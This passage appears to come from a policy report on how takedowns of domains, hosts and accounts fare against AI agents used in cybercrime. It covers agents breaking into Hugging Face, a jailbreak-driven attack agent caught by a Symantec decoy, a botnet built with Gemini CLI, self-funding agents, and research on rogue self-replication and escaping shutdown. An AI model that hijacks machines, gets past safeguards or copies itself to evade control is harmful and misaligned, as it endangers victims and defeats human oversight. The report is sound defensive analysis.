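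The agents encrypted most of the stolen secrets but left routine status messages readable, and HiddenLayer got most of the infrastructure names in its report from those messages. According to noze, a simple search of Hugging Face's own logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that the company found after reconstructing the agents' encryption key. Commercial AI models refused to help with much of this work because they couldn't distinguish the investigators from attackers, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

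The open repositories also exposed Hugging Face to other criminals. One contained a working credential for the company's Amazon cloud account, which stayed valid for a few hours after the agents uploaded it. Another credential, for a database, had no expiry date. A quick takedown would have protected these secrets from other criminals even if the agents had already copied them elsewhere.

Deleting the repositories didn't remove every copy. Hugging Face had sent the files to VirusTotal for malware scanning, and VirusTotal's subscribers could still download them when HiddenLayer published its findings on 31 July. HiddenLayer says access to the repositories has been shut off, but doesn't say who did it or when. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack*, by other researchers, traces dead drops to two named Hugging Face accounts and describes how the investigators stopped and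 contacted the company.

### Symantec's agent and the hijacked models

Every AI agent needs a model to decide what to do next. A criminal who uses a commercial model has to pay and may lose the account. The agent that the security company Symantec described on 21 October 2026 was designed to use other people's models instead.

Some organisations accidentally leave their AI models open to anyone on the internet. Symantec set up a decoy that looked like one of these models, and the operators sent it their complete instructions during the summer. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the instructions came with about 74 tools for finding targets, breaking into websites, stealing databases and controlling a botnet. The operators had built the tools and written a long jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards.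 The model was supposed to plan the attack and choose the tools, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

The decoy recorded the instructions without carrying them out. The record is good evidence of what the operators wanted the agent to do, but it doesn't show how many break-ins it completed. A day later, a second request came from a different address with a script for mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, doesn't identify where the operators' own software ran or where stolen data would have gone.

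The owner of a hijacked model can stop the abuse by requiring a password. If the operators are using a stolen key to a commercial model, the supplier can cancel the key. Either step takes effect immediately, but only for that model, and the tool is built to search for others. Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests, most of them attempts to find usable models, test stolen keys or find exposed configuration files.

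Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three other operators who used the lab's decoy model servers to power attack tools between March and May 2026. Poireault says the attractions of using such servers include anonymity, free computing and avoiding account bans. Model suppliers' bans are evidently enough of a nuisance that criminals look for ways around them.

### BOSSAI and the models that refused

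*BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis on 4 November 2026, describes a single operator in Taiwan who built a network of 12 AI agents. Some agents built and maintained the system, while others looked for weaknesses and attacked. The operator targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, and Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services providers, including the theft of medical and personal data.

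The operator used commercial models to build the infrastructure, but those models repeatedly refused to look for vulnerabilities or exploit them. Chinese open-weight models refused too, and some of their refusals included lectures on the law. The operator then ran uncensored open-weight models locally, but these were less capable and made many mistakes. The operator had told the agents to work without asking questions, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they classified it as outside their assignment.

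The refusals hindered the attack without anyone having to trace the operator or close an account, but they couldn't stop it once the operator switched to local models.

Several commercial models asked the BOSSAI operator to prove that the work was legal. Acronis couldn't tell how the models would have responded to a forged letter of authorisation. In the Gemini case, a criminal got most of what he wanted just by claiming to be an authorised security tester.

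### The botnet run through Gemini CLI

Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) reported in July that a Russian-speaking man known as "bandcampro" had used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line AI agent, to run a botnet. The botnet had only eight computers, all at one dental clinic, but it gave him access to the clinic's patient database.

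*Six Minutes to Compromise*, by TrendAI, part of Trend Micro, is unusually detailed because the researchers obtained logs of about 200 sessions between 19 March and 21 April. A man chose the target and the goals and typed his requests in Russian. The AI wrote the server software, installed it on a rented server, managed the infected computers and fixed faults. TrendAI estimates that the AI did all the coding, 90 per cent of the troubleshooting and 80 per cent of the design. The AI refused one request, for a program that would spread itself to as many machines as possible.

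The command server was reachable through a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that gives a machine a public address on Cloudflare's network. Firewalls and antivirus programs had started blocking the man's older setup, which also used Cloudflare tunnels, so on 23 March he told the AI to move to a new setup. The AI had a server running six minutes later.

The botnet took much longer to recover:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
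|---|---|
| 12:42 | The man tells the AI to carry out the move |
| 12:48 | The new server and tunnel are running |
| 14:20 | The man returns from a break; the AI finds no infected computers connected |
| 15:12 | The AI discovers that Cloudflare is dividing traffic between the old and new servers |
| 15:22 | The man shuts down the old server; all the computers reconnect |

The whole move took two hours and 40 minutes, including the man's break, and he still had to turn off the old server himself. TrendAI's figure of ten minutes for the repair counts only the last step. A human expert might not have been much faster, but the man didn't need to be an expert or hire one.

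The move also wasn't a response to a takedown, because the man still controlled the old server. Both servers seem to have shared a public address, since Cloudflare was dividing traffic between them. If a hosting provider had shut down the old server, the AI could have put a new one behind the same address. If Cloudflare had closed the tunnel and the account, the infected computers would probably have kept trying to reach an address that no longer worked. The AI could have built another server in six minutes, but the man would have needed some other way to tell the computers where it was.

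He also used a .com domain to deliver the malware to new victims. The registrar could have suspended that domain, and Google could have suspended the account he used for Gemini. TrendAI doesn't report that Google, Cloudflare, the registrar or the hosting provider took any of these steps.

TrendAI thinks takedowns still work but matter less when an attacker can rebuild quickly. The software, instructions and settings for the whole operation fitted into three text files totaling about 5 kilobytes, which another criminal could copy and give to a different AI agent. TrendAI recommends that after any server takedown, defenders also block traffic at the network level and watch for attempts to reconnect.

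### Suspending a domain or closing an account

| Case | What the attackers used | Who could act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Public services, stolen accounts and a hijacked container | Each service for its own part; OpenAI for the models | Hugging Face cut network access; OpenAI later removed files and shut down models |
| Symantec's agent | Hijacked AI models and changing addresses | The models' owners; suppliers for stolen keys | The decoy captured the instructions and ran nothing |
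| BOSSAI | Commercial models for building; local models for attacks | Commercial suppliers; the operator's internet provider | Commercial models refused to attack; local ones did, and Acronis confirmed breaches |
| Gemini CLI botnet | A rented server, a Cloudflare tunnel and a .com domain | The host, Cloudflare, the registrar and Google | The botnet survived its move; TrendAI reports no takedown |

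If an infected computer fetches its commands from a domain that a criminal registered, the registrar can suspend the domain or defenders can redirect it to a sinkhole, as they did with Lumma's domains. If the commands come from a public dataset on huggingface.co, either step would take the whole platform offline. ICANN's abuse rules don't apply either, because .co is Colombia's country-code domain. Hugging Face can delete the dataset, and it may be able to identify other machines that were using it from its logs. That could provide much of the benefit of a sinkhole without redirecting any traffic.

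Getting the platform to act in time is difficult. Hugging Face may have taken up to 13 days to remove some of the phishing pages that Aikido reported in October. The agents took less than nine hours to upload everything HiddenLayer found. A platform needs a fast route for reports about command channels and staff who can check them, since a file of encrypted text looks much less suspicious than a fake bank page.

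The account may also belong to an innocent person. OpenAI's agents found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with one another. If a platform closes a hijacked account, it punishes the owner, much as a registrar does when it suspends a compromised domain. The platform can usually revoke the stolen credential instead, remove the attacker's files and let the owner back in. A paste site that doesn't require accounts has fewer options, but it can delete the file and block the address that uploaded it.

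A company can block some public services on its own network. A dental clinic could probably block paste sites without its staff noticing, but Hugging Face could hardly block its own datasets. noze points out that filters based on a domain's reputation are also little help, because these services have excellent reputations.

How often a computer contacts a server can be a better clue to an intrusion than the server's domain. The infected computers in both the Hugging Face and Gemini cases checked for new commands every five seconds. Few people load the same page that often, so a company could look for this pattern whether the address belonged to a criminal or a well-known platform. However, ordinary software also checks for updates regularly, and an AI agent could easily vary the timing.

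## Registrars and hosts that sell directly to AI agents

The attacking agents of 2026 mostly worked through accounts that a person had opened for them or that they had hijacked. Agents can now also buy domain names and hosting directly. On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare and the payment company Stripe launched a protocol that lets an agent open a Cloudflare account, buy a domain name and put a site online. Several registrars also sell names to agents through their own integrations. Closing such a site is no harder than closing any other, but keeping its operator from returning depends on what the seller knows about the person behind the agent.

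### How an agent buys a domain and a host

Cloudflare (2026) divides the protocol into discovery, authorization and payment. Suppose a user wants a coding agent to build an online boot shop and publish it under a new domain name. The user installs Stripe's command-line program, signs in to Stripe and gives the agent its instructions.

For discovery, the agent runs a command that returns a machine-readable catalogue of services. It picks the ones the job requires, here a domain name and hosting, and the user doesn't need to know which company sells what.

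For authorization, Stripe vouches for the user's identity. If the user's email address already has a Cloudflare account, Cloudflare asks the user to give the agent access to it. Otherwise, Cloudflare immediately creates one. The agent then receives an API token, a secret key that lets it act on the account.

Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token to charge, so the agent never sees the card number. By default, the agent can spend up to $100 a month with each provider, but the user can raise the limit.

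An agent can buy a domain in seconds. Cloudflare's *Register domains wherever you build* (2026) describes three calls to the company's registrar, which search for names, check the price and register the domain. The last call requires only the domain name. Cloudflare fills in the account's default contact details, charges its default payment method and keeps the owner's details out of public records. Cloudflare's documentation includes an instruction for agents to ask the user before buying, but the company leaves it to the agent's designer to make sure they do. Mistakes are expensive because registrations are non-refundable. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* quotes a viewer who noticed that the user in the launch video asked for superseal.club and the agent chose superseal.cc.

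### What the checks would tell an investigator

According to InfoQ, a person still has to sign in to Stripe, accept the terms of service, set up billing and approve changes to the code. The first three steps and the spending cap are the protocol's only safeguards against a dishonest customer.

| Check | What an investigator could learn | How an abuser could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-in Stripe user | An email address, and probably when and from where the user signed in | A throwaway or stolen login |
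| Payment method | Which bank or card company to ask for the holder's name | A stolen card |
| Accepted terms | When somebody agreed to the rules | Accepting them |
| $100 monthly cap | Nothing about identity, though many accounts spending just under $100 would look suspicious | More accounts, or a higher limit |

Cloudflare's announcement doesn't mention identity documents, so "identity" here may mean little more than an email address and a working card. Some website builders ask for even less. The accepted terms give Cloudflare a contractual reason to close the account, though they don't identify anyone.

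Stripe's $100 monthly cap is meant to protect users from their own agents, but it also slows down bulk buying. At Cloudflare's price of $8.57 for a .com name, $100 buys 11 names. An agent that wanted 300 names to imitate a bank would need 28 Stripe users to get them within a month, if none of them raised the limit. Raising the limit would remove this obstacle, and Cloudflare doesn't describe any check on users who raise it.

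A scammer who buys everything this way is easier to shut down than one who uses several companies. The domain name, the site's files and the relay are all in one Cloudflare account, so Cloudflare can shut them off together. The scammer can't quickly move the name, because names under generic top-level domains such as .com usually can't be transferred to another registrar for 60 days after registration. To start again, the scammer needs another Stripe login and another way to pay, and an agent's speed doesn't help much in getting either.

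The same catalogue could weaken other companies' checks. InfoQ reports that the catalogue also includes AgentMail, which provides mailboxes for agents, and Twilio, which rents out phone numbers. An agent with both could answer the confirmation messages that registrars send to new customers. But if it bought them through Stripe, the mailbox, the phone number and the domain would all be traceable to the same Stripe user.

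### When another platform replaces Stripe

Any platform with signed-in users can take Stripe's role, which Cloudflare calls the "Orchestrator". A company that makes a coding agent, for example, could create a Cloudflare account for one of its users with a single request.

Cloudflare would then know only what the platform acting as Orchestrator knows about a customer. A bank could vouch for customers whose passports it had seen, but a website builder might have only an email address. Cloudflare's announcement sets no minimum standard for checking users. The $100 cap might also disappear, since Stripe sets it. Cloudflare has promised a fuller specification, which would be a good place to require both a minimum standard and a cap.

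An investigator would have to get the user's details from the platform, which might be in another country. If the platform didn't answer, Cloudflare could still close each abusive account it found. It could also stop accepting new users from a careless platform. That is a strong threat, but carrying it out would also hurt the platform's honest customers.

Cloudflare also plans a "registrar-as-a-service", which would let website builders and AI companies sell domain names inside their own products. It aimed to launch the service in 2026. Cloudflare would then know more of its customers only through another company.

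### Other sellers

Most other registrars with agent connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI programs use outside tools. *AI Agents and the Unravelling of the Domain Industry*, an essay by a co-founder of the registrar iwantmyname, lists NameSilo, name.com and GoDaddy among them. TechIntelPro reports that developers can get free access from name.com without going through a salesperson, and that people building software on Replit can register names as they work.

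According to the essay, a coding agent can connect itself to any registrar's ordinary API within hours, so a registrar that has had an API for ten years is already selling to agents, whether or not it advertises this. A rule that covered only official agent connections would miss most of the market.

Some smaller sellers advertise their services specifically for AI agents. InstaDomain accepts Stripe payments or USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, and sets up the domain's DNS at Cloudflare. Hoist lets customers sign up, buy domains and deploy through API calls.

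| Seller | What an agent can do there | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, through Stripe | Open an account, register names, publish a site | Stripe token, $100 default cap |
| NiceNIC | Register, renew and transfer names; change DNS records; check abuse cases | Account balance, which accepts cryptocurrency |
| InstaDomain | Buy names with DNS already set up | Stripe or USDC |
| Hoist | Sign up, register names, publish a site | Through its payment API |

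A cryptocurrency payment leaves a public record of the wallet it came from, but there is no bank that an investigator can ask for the owner's name. If InstaDomain sells a domain for USDC and the agent invents the contact details, the wallet may be the best lead.

### NiceNIC's record

NiceNIC, a registrar that ICANN accredited in 2006, lets people manage their domains by chatting with ChatGPT or Claude, once they have a NiceNIC account and authorise the connection. It advises customers to let the AI investigate but to approve sensitive changes themselves. Its API is free for active accounts, and its *Domain APIs for AI Agents* explains how to fund an account with cryptocurrency.

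One of its tools shows the current stage of an abuse case, what the customer must do and the deadline. An honest owner's agent could use it to notice a complaint overnight and start cleaning up a hacked site, but a phishing agent could check it every minute and move its victims to a new address before the deadline.

NiceNIC had more domain names reported for phishing from May to July 2026 than any other registrar in the Cybercrime Information Center's ranking. The centre counted 164,341, up 66 per cent on the previous three months. NiceNIC managed 301,406 names, so about 5,450 were reported for every 10,000 it managed, compared with 109 at NameSilo, 33 at Namecheap and 3 at GoDaddy. Cloudflare wasn't among the 20 registrars with the most reported names.

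The ratio of reported names to names under management can exceed 100 percent, because reported names accumulate over the period while the number under management is a snapshot that leaves out names already gone. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity in Domain Registrars* (2026) gives NiceNIC 272,696 reported names for the year to April, more than the 237,724 it managed. The counts also don't show whether a person, a script or an AI agent bought each name. NameSilo and GoDaddy have agent connections too but far lower rates, so the connection alone can't explain NiceNIC's high rate.

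A complaint doesn't prove phishing, but NiceNIC's figures suggest that most complaints about its names are justified. NiceNIC (2026) reports that in April it received complaints about 10,314 names, 28,176 in total. It paused 8,160 of the names (79 per cent) and later restored only 350. It took two days on average to respond, which meets SSAC's 48-hour target but is too slow for most phishing.

The Cybercrime Information Center counted an average of about 33,000 reported phishing names a month from February to April, more than three times the number in NiceNIC's April complaints. Either NiceNIC never received complaints about most of these names, or it dealt with them in some way that its monthly figures leave out. It could find many of them by checking blocklists. NiceNIC has joined the Trusted Notifier Network, a scheme for verified abuse reports, but says it will still review each report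 independently.

ICANN hasn't taken away NiceNIC's accreditation. In July 2025 it began auditing the registrars with the highest concentration of reported abuse, and it was still reviewing their answers in April (ICANN, 2026). It describes them by their abuse levels and doesn't name them. At ICANN's October meeting in Bali, its compliance staff reported an open case against a registrar that had failed to stop abuse quickly enough. Domain Brief notes that the governments' communiqué doesn't name that company. It's therefore unclear whether NiceNIC is involved in the audit or the open case.

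A registrar doesn't breach its ICANN contract just by having a high phishing count. Trustname lost its accreditation with fewer than 1,500 names because it didn't act promptly on confirmed cases. A registrar can sell far more names to phishers and keep its accreditation if it acts promptly on evidence it receives. ICANN's second policy process on DNS abuse is meant to address the sale of names to phishers.

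### ICANN's proposal to slow down new customers

ICANN doesn't limit how many domain names a customer can buy at once. According to GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for governments, ICANN's compliance department confirmed this in 2023 and said it didn't collect data on bulk registration. A GNSO team decided that year that the subject wasn't ready for a binding policy, partly because "bulk" had no clear definition.

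The idea returned in May 2025, when the NetBeacon Institute, which works on DNS abuse, proposed that new customers earn trust before they could use high-volume tools. In December the GNSO Council (2025) approved two policy development processes (PDPs). The first became the proposal on associated domains, which would apply after abuse had occurred. PDP 2 would apply before any abuse, but the Council left its start date open, depending on progress with the first.

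PDP 2 originally concerned API access for new customers, since registrars with open APIs had attracted more malicious names. Murphy (2026) explains in *ICANN rules could hamper agentic AI domain regs* that the draft charter now uses technology-neutral language because APIs may matter less in future. He quotes the charter's aim of keeping new or untrusted accounts from registering names "at scale" until they have "demonstrated basic trustworthiness". The charter doesn't mention AI agents, but Murphy thinks the drafters clearly had them in mind.

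The change closes a gap, because a rule about APIs wouldn't cover an agent that uses a browser to fill in a registrar's ordinary order form 300 times. At a June session for registries, some people worried that neither process addressed AI. One speaker thought the existing wording was enough because an agent uses an API to register domains in bulk (ICANN, 2026). That is true of many agents today, but the neutral wording also covers agents that don't use an API.

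Almost everything else is undecided. The working group, which didn't exist yet in July, will have to settle how many names count as "at scale", how a customer earns trust, how long that takes and what registrars must do in the meantime. Murphy expects ICANN to approve a policy no earlier than the end of 2027, with the rules taking effect perhaps in 2028. They would bind accredited registrars and their resellers.

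A reader who knew the process well commented under Murphy's article that most of the market already has strong protections around API and reseller access, and that very few registrars give access to anyone who asks. The commenter still supported a rule to "raise the floor" for those few, but gave no figures. If the commenter is right, the policy would require little change from most registrars, and its benefit would depend on whether ICANN could enforce it against the few with open access.

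The choice of test matters more for agents than for people. In public comments summarised by ICANN (2025), the anti-abuse company CleanDNS asked for the restrictions to depend on a customer's activity, such as the account's age and abuse history, and not only on identity. That would help honest customers who can't easily produce documents. But if a new account could buy only ten names in its first month, an agent that wanted 300 could open 30 accounts, buy one harmless name in each for a total of about $257, and buy the other 270 a month later. An agent could easily schedule those purchases, which a person might find too tedious.

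A registrar could make this harder by raising each account's limit gradually and looking for accounts that behave alike. It would also need exceptions for agencies and other honest bulk buyers. Commenters asked ICANN how such customers, and people in poorer countries, could show they are trustworthy without too much trouble.

### Evidence on identity checks

The EU already requires some checking of domain owners. Article 28 of its NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law, requires registries and registrars to keep accurate and complete data on them, including a name, an email address and a phone number. Registries and registrars must also have procedures for verifying the data and must answer justified requests for it within 72 hours. These duties extend to resellers and privacy services. EU countries had until 17 October 2024 to put the directive into national law. Article 28 doesn't require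 registrars to finish checking before a domain name works, so a phishing site could still run and shut down before the check is finished.

Governments want ICANN to close that gap for generic names. Domain Brief reports that their October communiqué cites studies in which checks before activation were associated with less abuse. Registrars agreed to keep discussing the current 15-day period, and the governments suggested that the discussions continue until ICANN's March 2027 meeting in Lisbon. The change could be made through another policy process or a contract amendment.

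Denmark is the usual example of strict checks. Danish residents can prove who they are with MitID, the national electronic login. Denmark's .dk has far less abuse than China's .cn, which also checks identities, but that comparison can't show how far abuse fell when Denmark introduced its checks. Criminals may also avoid .dk for other reasons, such as its small market. *INFERMAL* also found only a correlation between checks before purchase and less abuse.

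Interisle reports that FUNNULL kept acquiring names in generic domains after US sanctions against the group took effect in May 2025. If registrars couldn't keep out a group on a government list, they would probably do worse with an unknown new customer.

### Stolen identities, resellers and human fronts

Checks on contact details work badly against stolen identities. If an agent enters a real person's name and address and pays with that person's card, the details match, and the records lead investigators to the victim. Sending a code to the phone number on the form doesn't help if the agent has rented that number. An electronic login such as MitID is much harder to misuse, because a thief needs access to the login as well as the victim's details, but most domain buyers worldwide don't have one that a foreign registrar can check.

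An attacker can also use a verified identity by taking over an honest customer's agent. The iwantmyname co-founder warns of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions on a web page or in an email trick an agent into doing something its user never asked for. An attacker could make an agent with access to a company's domains point one of them at a phishing page. The registrar would see a long-standing customer with accurate details and would have to treat the name as compromised.

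When an agent buys a domain name through a reseller, the registrar's direct customer is the reseller, which may be an established, honest company that manages thousands of names. Under PDP 2, if a registrar tested only its direct customers, it would trust the reseller and let all of the reseller's new customers register in bulk. The limits have to apply to the final buyer, and the registrar needs a way to confirm that the reseller enforces them.

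A person willing to act as a front can get an agent past identity checks. A scammer could pay someone $50 to sign in to Stripe with their own details, accept the terms and add a card. The agent could do the rest, and even MitID would confirm that the customer was real. The check would still give the police someone to question, who might know who paid the $50. But fronts are often poor or badly informed, and some will have dealt only with an anonymous Telegram account.

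Identity checks would therefore be more effective if registrars also limited how many names each new person can buy. At 11 names per person, registering 300 phishing names would require 28 fronts and cost $1,400 for the fronts plus about $2,570 for the names. An agent could recruit and instruct the fronts by message, but it would depend on all 28 keeping quiet.

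## Self-funding agents and services with no human operator

Some developers now build AI agents to earn their own running costs. If such an agent stops when its money runs out, cutting it off from its customers should eventually shut it down, even if nobody can find the computer it runs on. Two projects from 2026, iLands and Automaton, are useful tests of this idea. Each depends heavily on one company, and there is little evidence that many of their agents cover their running costs.

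### iLands

iLands is an app and online network where people create AI agents that then act without step-by-step instructions. PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026), a July press release, names the operator as PawLogic, a start-up founded by Kaixin Tang. The agents spend tokens whenever they reason, communicate or use tools. They can earn more by working for people or for each other. An agent with no tokens goes dormant but keeps its history and assets.

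According to a statement by Tang that Smith (2026) reposted on Mastodon, about 1,000 tokens pay for $1 of computing, and new agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spend an average of about 230 a day. At that rate, an agent with no income would last between 13 and 43 days. Only 173 of more than 27,000 agents were dormant at the time, but Tang added that the company was covering much of the cost.

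In September, journalists and academics complained that iLands agents were flooding their inboxes. The offers included a $20 fact check and descriptions of street-view images, according to *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026). Jeff Sebo, who studies AI consciousness at New York University, counted about 40 emails in a week, most of them asking for a donation or paid work. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that an agent called Yun wrote that it had received no orders in 26 days and was trying to earn its first $20. At Tang's exchange rate, $20 would keep an average agent running for 87 days.

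Tang apologised to Sebo and said a review had found no instruction from the platform and no human coordination behind the emails. iLands added an unsubscribe link and said it was working on rate limits. PawLogic still bears some responsibility, because it gave the agents a way to send email and a token balance that falls with everything they do.

On 23 October, iLands (2026) counted 77,508 active agents. Its homepage features a few that have earned outside income, such as $25 for a history of the Hoosac Tunnel and $105 for a contract to improve a client's local visibility. Either sum would cover an average agent's costs for months, but these few examples don't show that the other agents could keep running without PawLogic's subsidy.

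PawLogic could stop almost all of these agents, since people created 77,356 of them inside iLands. It has already limited how many tokens they can transfer in a day. A group of agents that pooled tokens to rescue others got around the limit by recording IOUs, but that wouldn't help them if PawLogic switched the platform off. Users brought in the other 152 from outside, and those agents may keep running elsewhere even if PawLogic closes their iLands accounts.

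An outside company could stop the iLands emails without shutting down the agents. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes more than a dozen messages in three days, all from the domain ilands.app. A mail provider could block that domain and affect only iLands. The registrar could also put the domain on hold, but ICANN's rules don't require this for ordinary spam. Those rules don't cover the main site, ilands.ai, because .ai is Anguilla's country-code domain.

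### Automaton

Automaton, created by Sigil Wen, is open-source software for agents that pay for their own servers. According to the project's documentation (Conway Research's *Automaton*), an agent that cannot pay "stops existing."

A person starts the program, gives it a name and a first instruction, and enters a "creator address". The program generates a wallet on the Ethereum blockchain and uses it to sign up for Conway Cloud, where it can rent servers, use AI models and register domain names. It pays in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Conway advertises that no human needs to set up an account.

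When its balance falls, the agent switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks. It stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful agent can rent another server, put money in a new wallet and start a copy with its own instructions. The documentation describes what the software is meant to do and gives no figures for how many agents have earned enough to copy themselves.

The agents also have a written constitution that forbids harm, fraud and spam, and requires them to accept shutdown rather than break the rule against harm. The software protects this file from changes by the agent, and the creator has the right to inspect everything the agent modifies. But anyone can download the code and rewrite the constitution before starting an agent.

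Conway could stop any agent that runs on its cloud by closing the agent's server. Other companies could act against Conway. The suppliers of the models it offered, which included Claude, GPT and Gemini, could cancel its access, and any .com names have to come from an accredited registrar. Conway could not stop an agent whose owner had adapted the code to run on another host.

Payment is another weak point. Automaton uses x402, a protocol that lets an agent's software automatically pay the price a server charges for a request. Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* shows that agents built with Cloudflare's tools can pay this way too, so an agent that lost its account with Conway could look for other sellers. But Circle, which issues the widely used stablecoin USDC, can freeze the coins in a particular wallet. An agent would lose all its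 savings at once if it kept them in that wallet, but only part of them if it had divided them among several wallets or currencies.

### Cutting off a service from its customers

The case for using takedowns against a self-funding service has four premises:

1. The service needs customers.
2. Customers need a stable public address to reach it.
3. Somebody supplies that address.
4. That supplier can be found and will act.

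If all four are true, a takedown cuts off the agent's income. This stops the agent only if its savings run out before it finds another address. An iLands agent with 10,000 tokens could search for 43 days.

The first premise fails if somebody else pays. PawLogic subsidises its agents, and Automaton's creator can add funds to an agent with a single command. An agent with a rich or determined sponsor could run for years without selling anything.

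The table applies the premises to four kinds of agent without a sponsor.

| Agent | Does it need customers? | Does it need a stable public address? | Who can withdraw the address? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works by email or through marketplaces | Yes | Yes, but a mailbox or seller's account is enough | The mail provider or marketplace |
| Changes domain names daily | Yes, or victims | A shop does; a phishing operation may not | The registrar, usually too late |
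| Rents from a bulletproof host | Yes | Yes | The registrar; the host will refuse |
| Runs on hijacked machines | No, if it pays no bills | Only if it also sells something | Each machine's owner, for that machine |

An agent can do without its own domain. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier published an email from "Tenner", which claimed to be an AI agent with a rented server, $4.75 in a wallet and 24 hours to turn it into $10. Tenner ran its own mail server under a free hostname from sslip.io, a service that provides a name for any IP address. No registrar sold that name, and a hold on sslip.io would affect all its other users. Schneier accepts that Tenner may have been a person posing as an agent, but a person would face the same technical obstacles.

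Six of Tenner's seven messages were accepted. The seventh was refused because the server had no reverse DNS record, which links a numerical address back to a name. Only the owner of the address block can arrange such a record. The second sender had to use another company's mail service because most providers rejected mail from its own server.

An agent that only sends email therefore still needs a company whose mail other providers accept. One such company, x402email, charges USDC for each message and delivers it through Amazon, according to its *Terms of Service* (2025). The terms forbid unsolicited bulk or commercial email. x402email could refuse to serve a spamming agent, and Amazon could drop x402email if it didn't. The agent could return with a new wallet, but people replying to its old messages might no longer reach it.

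Marketplaces have similar power over agents. iLands features one agent with a novel on Amazon and another that sold a game adventure on itch.io. Either marketplace could remove the product or close the account without any action against a domain, and the agent would lose its reviews and regular customers. The argument still applies to these agents if "address" includes an account on someone else's platform.

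A shop that changed its domain name every day would lose most of its returning customers, much as the booters lost most of their visitors after the FBI seized their domains. It would also have to pay for each new name. At Cloudflare's price of $8.57, a .com domain costs as much as 37 days of computing for an average iLands agent.

A phishing agent doesn't need returning customers because it sends each victim the latest link. If it bought a new domain every day and the registrar took 48 hours to handle a complaint, the agent would already be using its third domain. The registrar would do better to look for customers who buy domains that often. A Telegram channel like Lumma's could point to the current domain, but that would give the agent a stable address again.

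A bulletproof host ignores complaints, but this protects only the agent's server. If the agent sells through a .com domain, the registrar can still suspend the domain. An agent can avoid the registrar by selling through a bare IP address, but it will struggle to attract ordinary customers. It might still do well with criminal customers, who are used to inconvenient addresses.

The argument for stopping an agent's sales is weakest when the agent runs on hijacked machines, because it has no rent to pay. It can also use somebody else's exposed AI model or run an open-weight model on a hijacked machine with enough memory. Owners will usually remove the agent once they know about it, but each can clean only their own machines. Finding the infected machines is therefore more useful than stopping the agent's sales.

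A shortage of customers seems to be a bigger problem than takedowns for the agents on iLands. One email to Koebler pitched a story about how agents were selling and almost nobody was buying. Tenner found that payment services took too long to release money. It also found a marketplace for agents that accepted a wallet key created 30 seconds earlier, with no identity check. But the rewards advertised there were about twice the money held for them, and the only job Tenner could have finished in time required a $13.27 stake, which it didn't have. Criminal agents may get money more easily because they can steal it.

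### Research on agents that copy themselves

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined whether AI agents outside anyone's control could earn money, buy computing power, copy themselves and avoid being shut down. It found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale.

Their example of how the agents might earn money was business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a supplier or manager and persuades a company to pay the wrong account. They estimated that capturing 5 per cent of this market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. This fraud needs convincing emails and somewhere to receive the money, but no public storefront. Banks can still freeze accounts and recover some payments, so agents would have to keep finding new accounts or people willing to lend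 theirs.

The agents could get computing power through shell companies or by buying ordinary gaming hardware. They could then spread it over many hidden sites, so that finding one wouldn't reveal the rest. A domain takedown would do little against such a network. After talking to experts, METR researchers concluded that agents could probably hide most of these sites if they used known anonymity methods competently.

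In 2024, the weakest part of the scenario was the assumption that AI agents were skilled enough to carry it out. The following year, the UK AI Security Institute tested the skills involved with *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), whose 20 groups of tasks covered getting money and computing power, copying a model's weights (the files that contain the trained model), installing the copy on another machine and keeping it running. The tests measured these steps separately, partly in simulated settings, so a good score didn't prove that a model could carry out the whole process.

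The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions, that number fell to nine. Models could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread themselves, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would survive for long.

The institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* put models' success rate on its self-replication tests at 60 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 took over real machines, but they still ran on OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI could switch them off. If a model had copied its weights to hidden hardware, its developer could not switch off that copy.

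Identity checks may also be less of an obstacle than *RepliBench* implied. Tenner reported that no identity check stopped it in 20 hours, because CAPTCHAs, its server address's poor reputation and rules against new accounts stopped it first. These defences are cheap and many sites already have them, but they also block honest agents, and stronger models or paid human helpers can get past some of them.

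### Shutting down parts of the internet

If agents had spread too widely to be taken down individually, governments might consider acting against the network as a whole. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined three last resorts: disabling electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computers. All three could do enormous damage, and none was certain to work.

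An internet shutdown could target the DNS or the routing system through which networks announce their addresses. Disrupting the DNS would stop most people from opening websites, but agents could keep using IP addresses they had saved. Disrupting routing would do more to stop copies of an agent in different places from communicating. It wouldn't switch off a copy that ran on its own hardware, and that copy could reconnect when the internet returned.

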